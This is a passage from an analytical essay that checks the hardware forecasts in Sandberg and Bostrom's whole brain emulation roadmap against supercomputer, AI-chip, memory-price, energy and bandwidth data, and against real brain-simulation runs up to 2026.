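Heat only partly explains the slowdown of the last few years. Only 27 machines were new to the TOP500 list in November 2026, the fewest ever, although demand for advanced chips was at a record high. 翁 reports that AI data centres are taking much of the new hardware, and that the list's organisers see growth moving there. Sandberg and Bostrom expected market changes to end the trend before physical limits did, but physical limits seem to have affected the TOP500 first, followed by market changes.

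### What $1 million buys

The roadmap's budget of $1 million in 2007 dollars equals about $1.6 million in 2026 dollars. The commodity formula predicts that this budget buys 2 to 3×10¹⁵ FLOPS in 2026, and the supercomputer formula predicts about 10¹⁸.

Press reports usually put Frontier's cost at about $600 million, or roughly $425 million in 2007 dollars. At that price it delivered 2,600 MFLOPS per dollar, so $1 million bought 2.6×10¹⁵ FLOPS in 2022. For that year, the cautious commodity formula gives about 600 MFLOPS per dollar and the optimistic supercomputer formula about 80,000. Frontier's performance per dollar was thus about four times the commodity forecast and one-thirtieth of the supercomputer forecast.

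The roadmap assumed that Roadrunner cost $100 million, but *IBM Computer Achieves Petaflop Performance* (Jackson and Jackson, 2008) gives a price of around $130 million. From Roadrunner at that higher price to Frontier, supercomputer performance per dollar grew tenfold every 5.6 years. This supports the suspicion that tenfold growth every 3.7 years was never a price trend.

For a smaller purchase, the answer depends on numerical precision, the number of bits a chip uses for each number. Linpack requires 64-bit arithmetic. Neural networks work with 16 bits or fewer, and circuits for short numbers are much smaller, so AI chips devote most of their area to those circuits. The table uses two Nvidia chips from 2022: the H100, built for data centres, and the RTX 4090, a graphics card for games. It assumes that each H100 costs $45,000, including its share of a server, and that each RTX 4090 costs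 $1,600, with half the budget for a graphics-card system spent on everything else. These prices are approximate, but a twofold error would not change any verdict below.

| Chip and precision | Peak per chip (teraflops) | Peak for $1 million in 2007 dollars (FLOPS) | Short of 10¹⁸ by |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 64-bit | 67 | 2×10¹⁵ | 430 times |
| H100, 32-bit | 67 | 2×10¹⁵ | 430 times |
| RTX 4090, 32-bit | 83 | 4×10¹⁶ | 25 times |
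| H100, 16-bit | 990 | 3.5×10¹⁶ | 30 times |
| H100, 8-bit | 1,980 | 7×10¹⁶ | 15 times |

The commodity formula is about right at 64 bits. The H100 figure would be somewhat lower if measured with Linpack, since Eagle, a Microsoft machine built from these chips, achieves two thirds of its theoretical peak on that benchmark. At 32 bits, gaming cards do more than ten times better than the formula predicts, which puts them about seven years ahead of it.

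The roadmap's footnote prices graphics chips at $0.20 per gigaflop, which was already well over a thousand times better than the commodity line in 2008. Their price-performance has since improved only about fifteenfold, so the gap has narrowed.

None of these options comes close to the supercomputer formula. Newer AI chips mostly improve performance at the lowest precisions. The HPL-MxP benchmark solves the same kind of problem as Linpack but does most of the arithmetic with lower-precision numbers. SoftBank's CHIE-4 runs 24.4 times as fast on it as on Linpack, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026). JUPITER, a German exascale machine with an older generation of Nvidia chips, runs 7.9 times as fast, and LineShine, which has no accelerators, runs only 3.6 times as fast. At 4 bits, $1 million spent on the newest chips probably buys within a small factor of 10¹⁸ operations per second, but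 a 4-bit number can take only sixteen values.

### Which precision a neuron model needs

Rounding limits how few bits a model can use to store a number. If a model stores a neuron's voltage, about −65 millivolts at rest, as a standard 16-bit floating-point number, the nearest values it can store are 0.0625 millivolts apart. A voltage drifting by 0.2 millivolts per millisecond would change by 0.02 millivolts in each of level 5's 0.1-millisecond time steps. That is less than half the spacing, so the computer would round back to the old value at every step and the voltage would never change. With 32 bits, the spacing is about 0.000008 millivolts, which is small enough to record the drift.

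Programmers can partly work around this, for instance by rounding up or down at random so that the average is correct. But 32-bit arithmetic seems the natural choice for electrophysiology, which would make 64-bit Linpack a stricter standard than an emulation needs.

A level 4 emulation could use lower-precision numbers for much of its work. Most of its load comes from synapses, and Sandberg and Bostrom cite estimates that a synapse stores only 3 to 5 bits. A program could store synaptic strengths at low precision and sum them at higher precision, as AI chips already do. However, those chips reach their listed speeds by multiplying dense blocks of numbers. A neuron connects to perhaps 10,000 of the brain's 10¹¹ neurons, so most entries in such a block would be zero. A spiking network would therefore be unlikely to approach the chips' listed 16-bit and 8-bit speeds.

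The same caution applies to the HPL-MxP benchmark. El Capitan, the second-ranked machine, reaches 16.7 exaflops on it, more than the 10¹⁹ FLOPS that the roadmap's inputs imply for level 4. The benchmark computes a rough answer in fast, low-precision arithmetic and then refines it to 64-bit accuracy. A brain model that runs step by step has no final answer to refine, and its early rounding errors affect every later step.

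### AI data centres

If low-precision arithmetic counts, the TOP500 leaves out most of the world's computing power. The Next Platform (2025) notes that the list is incomplete even for conventional supercomputing, and AI companies rarely submit their clusters. 翁 cites estimates by Epoch AI, a research group, that installed AI computing is equivalent to more than 15 million H100s and that the capacity added each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. That rate means tenfold growth every 2.5 years, which is faster than the roadmap's supercomputer trend, though it reflects larger purchases as well as better chips.

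About 100,000 H100s have a combined 16-bit peak of 10²⁰ FLOPS, which matches the roadmap's trend for the largest machine in 2026. AI companies run single clusters of that size. The forecast for the largest machine therefore looks nearly right if one measures 64-bit performance in 2008 and 16-bit performance later. That switch gives a one-time gain of around fifteenfold on an H100, and the rest comes from AI companies spending far more than any supercomputing centre can afford.

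The 15 million H100-equivalents would have a combined 16-bit peak of about 1.5×10²² FLOPS. If a neuron model could use the chips at full speed, that would meet the printed level 5 demand for one human brain, or the corrected demand of 10²¹ FLOPS per brain for about fifteen brains.

### Energy

The roadmap's budgets cover the cost of hardware but not the cost of running it. At LineShine's 52 gigaflops per watt, a real-time emulation of a human brain would draw the following power.

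| Level | Printed demand (FLOPS) | Power | Power at the corrected demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Spiking network | 10¹⁸ | 19 megawatts | 190 megawatts (10¹⁹) |
| 5 Electrophysiology | 10²² | 190 gigawatts | 19 gigawatts (10²¹) |
| 6 Metabolome | 10²⁵ | 190 terawatts | – |

A living brain runs on about 20 watts. Level 4 at the printed demand is within reach of a large computing centre, but its electricity would cost about $17 million a year at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. If a $1 million computer drew that much power, its electricity would cost as much as the computer itself in three weeks. Level 5 at the corrected demand needs the output of about nineteen large nuclear reactors, and level 6 needs roughly ten times as much energy as humanity uses for all purposes.

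Running the emulation more slowly reduces the power in proportion, but not the energy per second of simulated brain activity. At a thousandth of real time, level 5 would draw 19 megawatts at the corrected demand. Lower precision would also reduce the power, for software that could use it. If El Capitan draws the same power on HPL-MxP as on Linpack, it performs about 560 gigaflops per watt, which would divide every figure in the table by about eleven.

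Efficiency has improved more slowly than either of the roadmap's trends. The most efficient technology on the 2008 list delivered 0.488 gigaflops per watt, and the most efficient machine in June 2026 delivers 73.3, a tenfold gain every 8.3 years. Bringing the corrected level 5 demand down to 19 megawatts would require a thousand times LineShine's efficiency, which would take about 25 years at that rate. Recent progress has been slower. The most efficient machine in June 2022 delivered 62.7 gigaflops per watt, so efficiency improved by only 17% over the next four years.

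### The processing dates so far

In the table, "late" means hardware reached the target after the forecast year, and "missed" means the forecast year has come and hardware still hasn't reached the target. Performance figures are for 64-bit precision unless the table gives another precision. Dates for a $1 billion budget use the roadmap's adjustment for larger budgets, except where the table refers to the formula.

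| Forecast | Due | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Largest machine** | | | |
| Level 3, 10¹⁵ FLOPS | 2008 | Roadrunner, 2008 | Met |
| Level 4, 10¹⁸ | 2019 | Frontier, 2022; possibly an unlisted Chinese machine in 2021 | Late |
| Level 4, corrected to 10¹⁹ | 2023 | LineShine is 4.5 times short; El Capitan exceeds it in mixed precision | Missed |
| Level 5 and finer | 2033 or later | – | Not yet due |
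| **500th machine** | | | |
| Level 4, 10¹⁸ | 2027 | 350 times short | Not yet due |
| **$1 million** | | | |
| Level 3, supercomputer estimate as printed | 2008 | Around 2020, judging by Roadrunner's and Frontier's prices; 2008 for graphics chips at 32-bit peak | Late |
| Level 3, supercomputer formula | 2015 | As above | Late |
| Level 3, commodity estimate | 2023 | By 2022 | Met |
| Level 4, supercomputer estimate as printed | 2019 | Hundreds of times short in 2026 | Missed |
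| Level 4, supercomputer formula | 2026 | Hundreds of times short; about 30 times at 16-bit peak | Missed |
| Level 4, commodity estimate | 2042 | Price trend roughly on course | Not yet due |
| Level 5 and finer, both estimates | 2033 or later | – | Not yet due |
| **$1 billion** | | | |
| Level 4, supercomputer formula | 2015 | Frontier, 2022 | Late |
| Level 4, commodity estimate | 2023 | Frontier, 2022 | Met |
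| Level 5, supercomputer estimate as printed | 2022 | Thousands of times short | Missed |

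## Memory, data movement and what real brain simulations have needed

The roadmap's memory dates rested on a longer and steadier record than its processing dates. Sandberg and Bostrom took their memory prices from a series collected by John McCallum, a retired computer scientist. Using that series with data up to 2018, Bergal (2020) found that a tenfold fall in price took 5.1 years on average, close to the roadmap's 4.8. But the decline slowed soon after the roadmap came out. From 2010 the price fell by only 15% a year, or tenfold every 14 years. A second dataset, from a market research firm, gives 18.5 years for a tenfold fall.

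### The price of working memory

Level 4 needs 8,000 terabytes of memory. To buy that much for $1 million in 2019, memory had to cost $0.125 per gigabyte in 2007 dollars, or about $0.15 in 2019 dollars. Desmos' *log() of RAM prices over time*, a user's copy of McCallum's series, puts the actual price in early 2019 at $3.70 to $4.30 per gigabyte. TechPowerUp's *PC Memory Prices in Free Fall, Time to Upgrade* (2019) listed 32-gigabyte kits from $144, or $4.50 per gigabyte.

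Since then memory has become far more expensive. Burke, Williams and Thang (2026), in *Memory Companies Have Destroyed the Consumer Market*, found that the price of a 64-gigabyte kit rose from $240 to between $1,300 and $1,400 in a year. The contract price of a basic one-gigabyte chip reached $27.50 in October 2026, up from $2.90 in June 2016, according to 财联社's *10月DRAM价格再创新高，机构：四季度涨价态势延续* (2026). The table shows how much memory the roadmap's budget buys at these prices.

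| Date | Product | Price per gigabyte | Bought by $1 million in 2007 dollars | Short of level 4 by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2019 | Cheap retail memory | $3.70–4.50 | 270–330 terabytes | 24–29 times |
| September 2025 | 64-gigabyte retail kit | $3.75 | 410 terabytes | 19 times |
| September 2026 | The same kit | $20–22 | 73–79 terabytes | 100–110 times |
| October 2026 | Basic chips, contract price | $27.50 | 58 terabytes | 140 times |

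The roadmap's dates imply that the same budget bought about 40 terabytes in 2008, so the amount it buys has less than doubled in eighteen years. Server memory is even more expensive. Burke's team priced 512 gigabytes at $23,811 ($46 per gigabyte), up from $4,200.

The surge in memory prices comes from the market, not from a technical barrier. Rojas (2026), in *A basic memory chip for everyday laptops hit $27.50 in October*, points out that the chip itself has not changed; the three companies that make nearly all advanced memory now serve data centres first. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports that memory revenue rose 369% over a year in which shipments grew by about 4%, so the average price rose to roughly four and a half times its earlier level. Prices may fall again, though probably not soon. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026)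 reports forecasts of flat or rising prices in every quarter of 2027.

But the forecast had failed well before the surge. If prices returned to their September 2025 level and then resumed the post-2010 trend of a tenfold fall every 14 years, closing the nineteenfold gap would take about 18 years, so $1 million would buy enough memory for level 4 in the early 2040s. The commodity estimate has processing for level 4 arriving in 2042, so memory would no longer arrive well before processing.

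### Disc and flash

The dates in the roadmap's memory table follow the trend for working memory, although its heading, "Storage demands", might suggest disc space. The dates would have been much too late as a forecast for discs. Hard disc prices fell to $0.125 per gigabyte around 2009 and to about two cents by 2019, when 8,000 terabytes cost roughly $160,000.

Flash drives, which are faster, also came within the budget for a while. Burke's team paid $390 for a 4-terabyte drive in 2024, and the same model cost $1,100 in September 2026. At those prices, the cost of 8,000 terabytes rose from $780,000 to $2.2 million, compared with an inflation-adjusted budget of about $1.6 million.

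Flash drives and hard discs are both too slow to run a brain model from. A fast 4-terabyte flash drive takes about nine minutes to read in full, and a large hard disc takes most of a day.

### Memory in the largest machines

Exascale machines use two kinds of working memory. High-bandwidth memory sits in stacks beside the processor and is very fast. Ordinary memory is slower but, at least until recently, has been much cheaper.

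| Machine | High-bandwidth memory (petabytes) | Ordinary memory (petabytes) | Total | Level 4 (8 petabytes) | Level 5 (10 petabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 4.6 | 4.6 | 9.2 | Enough | Not enough |
| Aurora | 9.5 | 10.9 | 20.4 | Enough | Enough |
| El Capitan | 5.4 | – | 5.4 | Not enough | Not enough |
| JUPITER | 2.3 | 2.9 | 5.2 | Not enough | Not enough |

Sandberg left memory out of his 2014 model because he thought the storage requirement was "very likely fulfilled many years before" the processing requirement. By the roadmap's printed figures, this was wrong for level 4 on the largest machines. Frontier, the first listed machine with enough processing power, also had just enough memory. El Capitan has nearly twice the processing power that level 4 needs, but only two thirds of the memory.

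Sandberg's decision to leave out memory looks more reasonable under the corrected demands. If level 4 needs 10¹⁹ FLOPS, Frontier and Aurora have enough memory for it but still lack the processing power. At level 5 he was clearly right, since Aurora has twice the memory required but less than a hundredth of the processing power. Most of his scenarios drew level 5 or something near it, so the omission probably had little effect on his results.

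The balance has shifted because builders added processors much faster than memory. Zanichelli and colleagues compare El Capitan with Japan's Earth Simulator as it stood in 2004. El Capitan has 42,400 times the processing power but only 540 times the memory. On average, processing power grew tenfold every 4.3 years and memory every 7.3 years.

### The memory dates so far

The verdicts mean the same as they do for processing. For memory, the roadmap made forecasts only for a fixed budget, so the rows for the largest machine are a more lenient test.

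| Forecast | Due | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| **$1 million, working memory** | | | |
| Level 3, 50 terabytes | 2008 | Roughly affordable in 2008, and only just affordable in late 2026 | Met |
| Level 4, 8,000 terabytes | 2019 | 24–29 times short in 2019, 100–140 times in late 2026 | Missed |
| Level 5, 10,000 terabytes | 2019 | 30–37 times short in 2019, 130–170 times in late 2026 | Missed |
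| Level 6, 10⁶ terabytes | 2029 | More than 10,000 times short | Not yet due |
| **Largest machine, working memory** | | | |
| Level 4 | 2019 | Frontier, 2022 | Late |
| Level 5 | 2019 | Aurora, 2023 | Late |
| **$1 million, hard disc** | | | |
| Levels 4 and 5 | 2019 | Around 2009 or 2010 | Met |

### Moving the data

A computer with enough memory and processing power can still be too slow if it can't move data between memory and processors quickly enough. Sandberg and Bostrom found that memory access times had improved only tenfold in 18.9 years, and disc access times tenfold in 29.3, and they warned that capacity was growing faster than access speed. An emulation might therefore need many processors, each with its own memory, instead of a few very powerful ones. Supercomputers did develop that way, but the Roadmap's demand figures and dates don't allow for access speed.

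If a level 4 model's program touches all 8×10¹⁵ bytes at each of a thousand steps per second, it has to move 8×10¹⁸ bytes per second. El Capitan uses AMD MI300A processors, each of which can read its 128 gigabytes of memory at up to 5.3 terabytes per second. The machine's 5.4 petabytes of memory imply about 42,000 processors, with a combined bandwidth of about 2.2×10¹⁷ bytes per second, 36 times less than the model needs. Each processor takes 24 milliseconds to read its own memory once, but a level 4 time step lasts one millisecond.

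If a simulation updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, then at one spike per second each synapse's data moves once a second instead of a thousand times. The traffic falls to 8×10¹⁵ bytes per second, under 4% of El Capitan's bandwidth. That leaves ample margin, even though programs rarely reach the full bandwidth when they access scattered memory locations.

The network between processors is the harder problem. At the same firing rate, 10¹⁵ spikes arrive at synapses every second. Sending each one as a separate four-byte message would take 4×10¹⁵ bytes per second. El Capitan's network links carry about 25 gigabytes per second for each processor, or 10¹⁵ bytes per second in total, so they are about four times too slow. Sending each spike only once to each processor that needs it, and looking up the synapses there, doesn't help much if the wiring is random, because a neuron's 10,000 targets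 would be spread over nearly 9,000 of the 42,000 processors. Real brains have mostly short connections, so a program that keeps neighbouring neurons on the same processor could send considerably fewer messages.

This trick helps much less at level 5, because voltages change continuously in every compartment. A model that updates 10¹⁶ bytes 10,000 times a second moves 10²⁰ bytes per second, about 450 times El Capitan's bandwidth. The machine's arithmetic falls short by a similar factor, about 570 at the corrected demand. A simple level 4 program, by contrast, is limited more by bandwidth than by arithmetic.

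The sources seem to disagree about how much computation event-driven updating saves. Zanichelli and colleagues expect it to cut computation by a couple of orders of magnitude or more, although they warn that managing the queue of events could cancel the gain in dense, active networks. In the roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom said time-driven and event-driven simulation were about equally fast. Most of the disagreement probably comes from different definitions. The roadmap's time-driven method already updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, whereas Zanichelli and colleagues' time-based programs update every synapse at every step.

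Benchmark results support this. High Performance Conjugate Gradients (HPCG) solves a sparse system of equations, in which the processor does only a few operations on each number it fetches, so the score depends largely on memory and network speed. LineShine, the fastest machine on Linpack, reaches 22 petaflops on HPCG, 1% of its Linpack result. If a spiking network ran no more efficiently than HPCG, LineShine would reach only 1/45 of the printed level 4 demand, although its Linpack result is twice that demand. The HPCG record has risen by about 40% since Japan's Fugaku reached 16 petaflops in 2020, while the Linpack record has grown fivefold.

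Zanichelli's team conclude that the main hardware limits for brains of mammalian size are memory capacity and the links between processors, and no longer raw processing power. They report that every two years, peak processing speed has tripled, while memory bandwidth has grown 1.6-fold and bandwidth between processors 1.4-fold. They estimate requirements for two models: integrate-and-fire neurons with simple synapses, and five-compartment Hodgkin–Huxley neurons whose synapses briefly weaken or strengthen with use. One modern graphics processor has enough computing power and memory for a roundworm or fruit fly brain. A mouse brain needs a fairly small cluster. A human brain needs one on the scale of Colossus, xAI's cluster of 100,000 H100 chips, provided the links between processors are fast enough. Neither model includes long-term learning, so the emulation could not form new memories.

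### What real simulations needed

Actual simulation runs can be used to check all these figures. Multiplying a machine's speed by the slowdown and dividing by the number of synapses gives the operations the machine could have performed per synapse for each second of simulated brain activity. This measures the computing capacity the run occupied rather than the arithmetic it performed. The roadmap's inputs for level 4 imply 10⁴ operations per synapse per second, but its printed total implies 10³.

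| Run | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron model | Hardware | Slowdown | Operations available per synapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Gene, 2006 | 2.2×10⁷ | 1.1×10¹⁰ | Hodgkin–Huxley, 6 compartments | 11.5 teraflops | 5,942 | 6×10⁶ |
| Blue Gene/L, 2007 | 8×10⁶ | 5×10¹⁰ | Izhikevich, with learning | 4,096 processors | 10 | 2×10³ |
| K computer, 2013 | 1.7×10⁹ | 1.0×10¹³ | Single-point spiking | 82,944 processors | 2,400 | 2×10⁶ |
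| Digital Twin Brain, 2024 | 8.6×10¹⁰ | 4.8×10¹³ | Integrate-and-fire | 14,012 graphics processors | Roughly 65–120 | About 3×10⁵ |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku, 2025 | 9×10⁶ | 2.6×10¹⁰ | Hodgkin–Huxley type, hundreds of compartments | Nearly all of Fugaku | About 32 | 5×10⁸ |

The first two runs come from the roadmap, which lists the 2006 simulation at 1,045 FLOPS per synapse. That figure is the machine's speed divided by the number of synapses, with no adjustment for how slowly the simulation ran. One second of activity took 5,942 seconds to compute, so running in real time would have required about six million FLOPS per synapse.

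The 2007 run shows that a spiking network can come close to the roadmap's estimate. Its programmers optimised the synaptic updates and combined all the spikes from one processor to another into a single message, and the neurons fired rarely. The K computer run, by the Japanese institute RIKEN with partners including the Jülich Research Centre in Germany, used about a thousand times as much hardware per synapse. It was designed to fit the largest possible network into memory, so speed was secondary. Each synapse took 24 bytes, three times the roadmap's allowance. At that rate, 10¹⁵ synapses would need 24 petabytes, more memory than Aurora has.

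Fudan University's Digital Twin Brain has as many neurons as a human brain, but only about 560 synapses per neuron, for a total of one twentieth of the roadmap's synapse count. (The operation count in the table assumes ten teraflops per graphics processor.) The Fudan team describes the workload as limited by communication and memory access, and built a two-stage routing scheme to reduce traffic between processors. Researchers in Jülich reported in late 2025 that their spiking-network software can scale on JUPITER to the size of the human cortex, with 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. JUPITER's high-bandwidth memory allows about 23 bytes per connection, close to what the K computer used, so a network with ten times as many connections would not fit.

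The mouse cortex model, by the Allen Institute and Japanese collaborators, is the best test of level 5. With about 300 compartments per neuron, it has some 3×10⁹ compartments. Fugaku had about 5×10⁹ operations available per compartment per simulated second, 5,000 times the 10⁶ allowed in the corrected level 5 demand. Part of the difference arises because these neurons have more kinds of ion channel than the Hodgkin–Huxley model. But the size of the difference suggests that the processors also spent much of their time waiting for data or running well below peak speed. Better software could reduce some of this inefficiency, but a human brain would still have several hundred thousand times as many compartments.

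Sandberg and Bostrom expected early emulations to run close to real time. They argued that simulations run slowly mostly because researchers choose a model size that fits their machine and accept a tolerable wait. The K computer run fits that explanation. Sandberg and Bostrom also noted that modellers choose network structures that suit the hardware, whereas an emulation has to copy the structure of the scanned brain, so it could well run slower than a simulation of the same size.

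### Why a network of human size is not an emulation

In 2005 Izhikevich ran a network of 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁵ synapses, the roadmap's full level 4 count, on 27 processors. Simulating one second of activity took 50 days. The program did not require thousands of terabytes of memory because it generated each connection at random when needed and then discarded it.

Regenerating connections instead of storing them works only because it doesn't matter which neuron connects to which in these networks. A short program and a starting number for the random generator fully specify such a network. In a person's brain, memories and skills presumably depend on the specific connections and their strengths, which no short formula can regenerate, so Sandberg and Bostrom judged the method ill suited to emulation. The later runs do store their connections, and some use real data. The Fudan model takes its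 large-scale wiring from brain scans, and its parameters are adjusted until the simulated activity resembles a person's scan. But those scans cannot resolve single neurons, so the individual connections are filled in statistically. Runs like these test whether hardware can simulate a brain-sized network, but they do not reproduce any particular person's brain.

### Matching what a brain can do

A lower, widely quoted figure comes from Joe Carlsmith's 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOPS is enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. The first number equals the roadmap's demand for level 3, and the second equals its corrected demand for level 5.

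Carlsmith, however, asked how much computing a machine needs to perform the brain's tasks as well as the brain does, given the right software. An emulation could need far more computation for the same abilities, because it has to copy the brain's own method, however inefficient, instead of using any method that works.

One of Carlsmith's methods starts from the brain's mechanisms. It assumes that 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes arrive at synapses each second and allows one to a hundred operations for each, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOPS. The estimate for the event-driven version of level 4, 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOPS, falls within that range. A single H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16 bits, enough to match a brain by Carlsmith's central estimate. But its 80 gigabytes of memory are only a hundred-thousandth of what the roadmap allows for storing a brain's connections.
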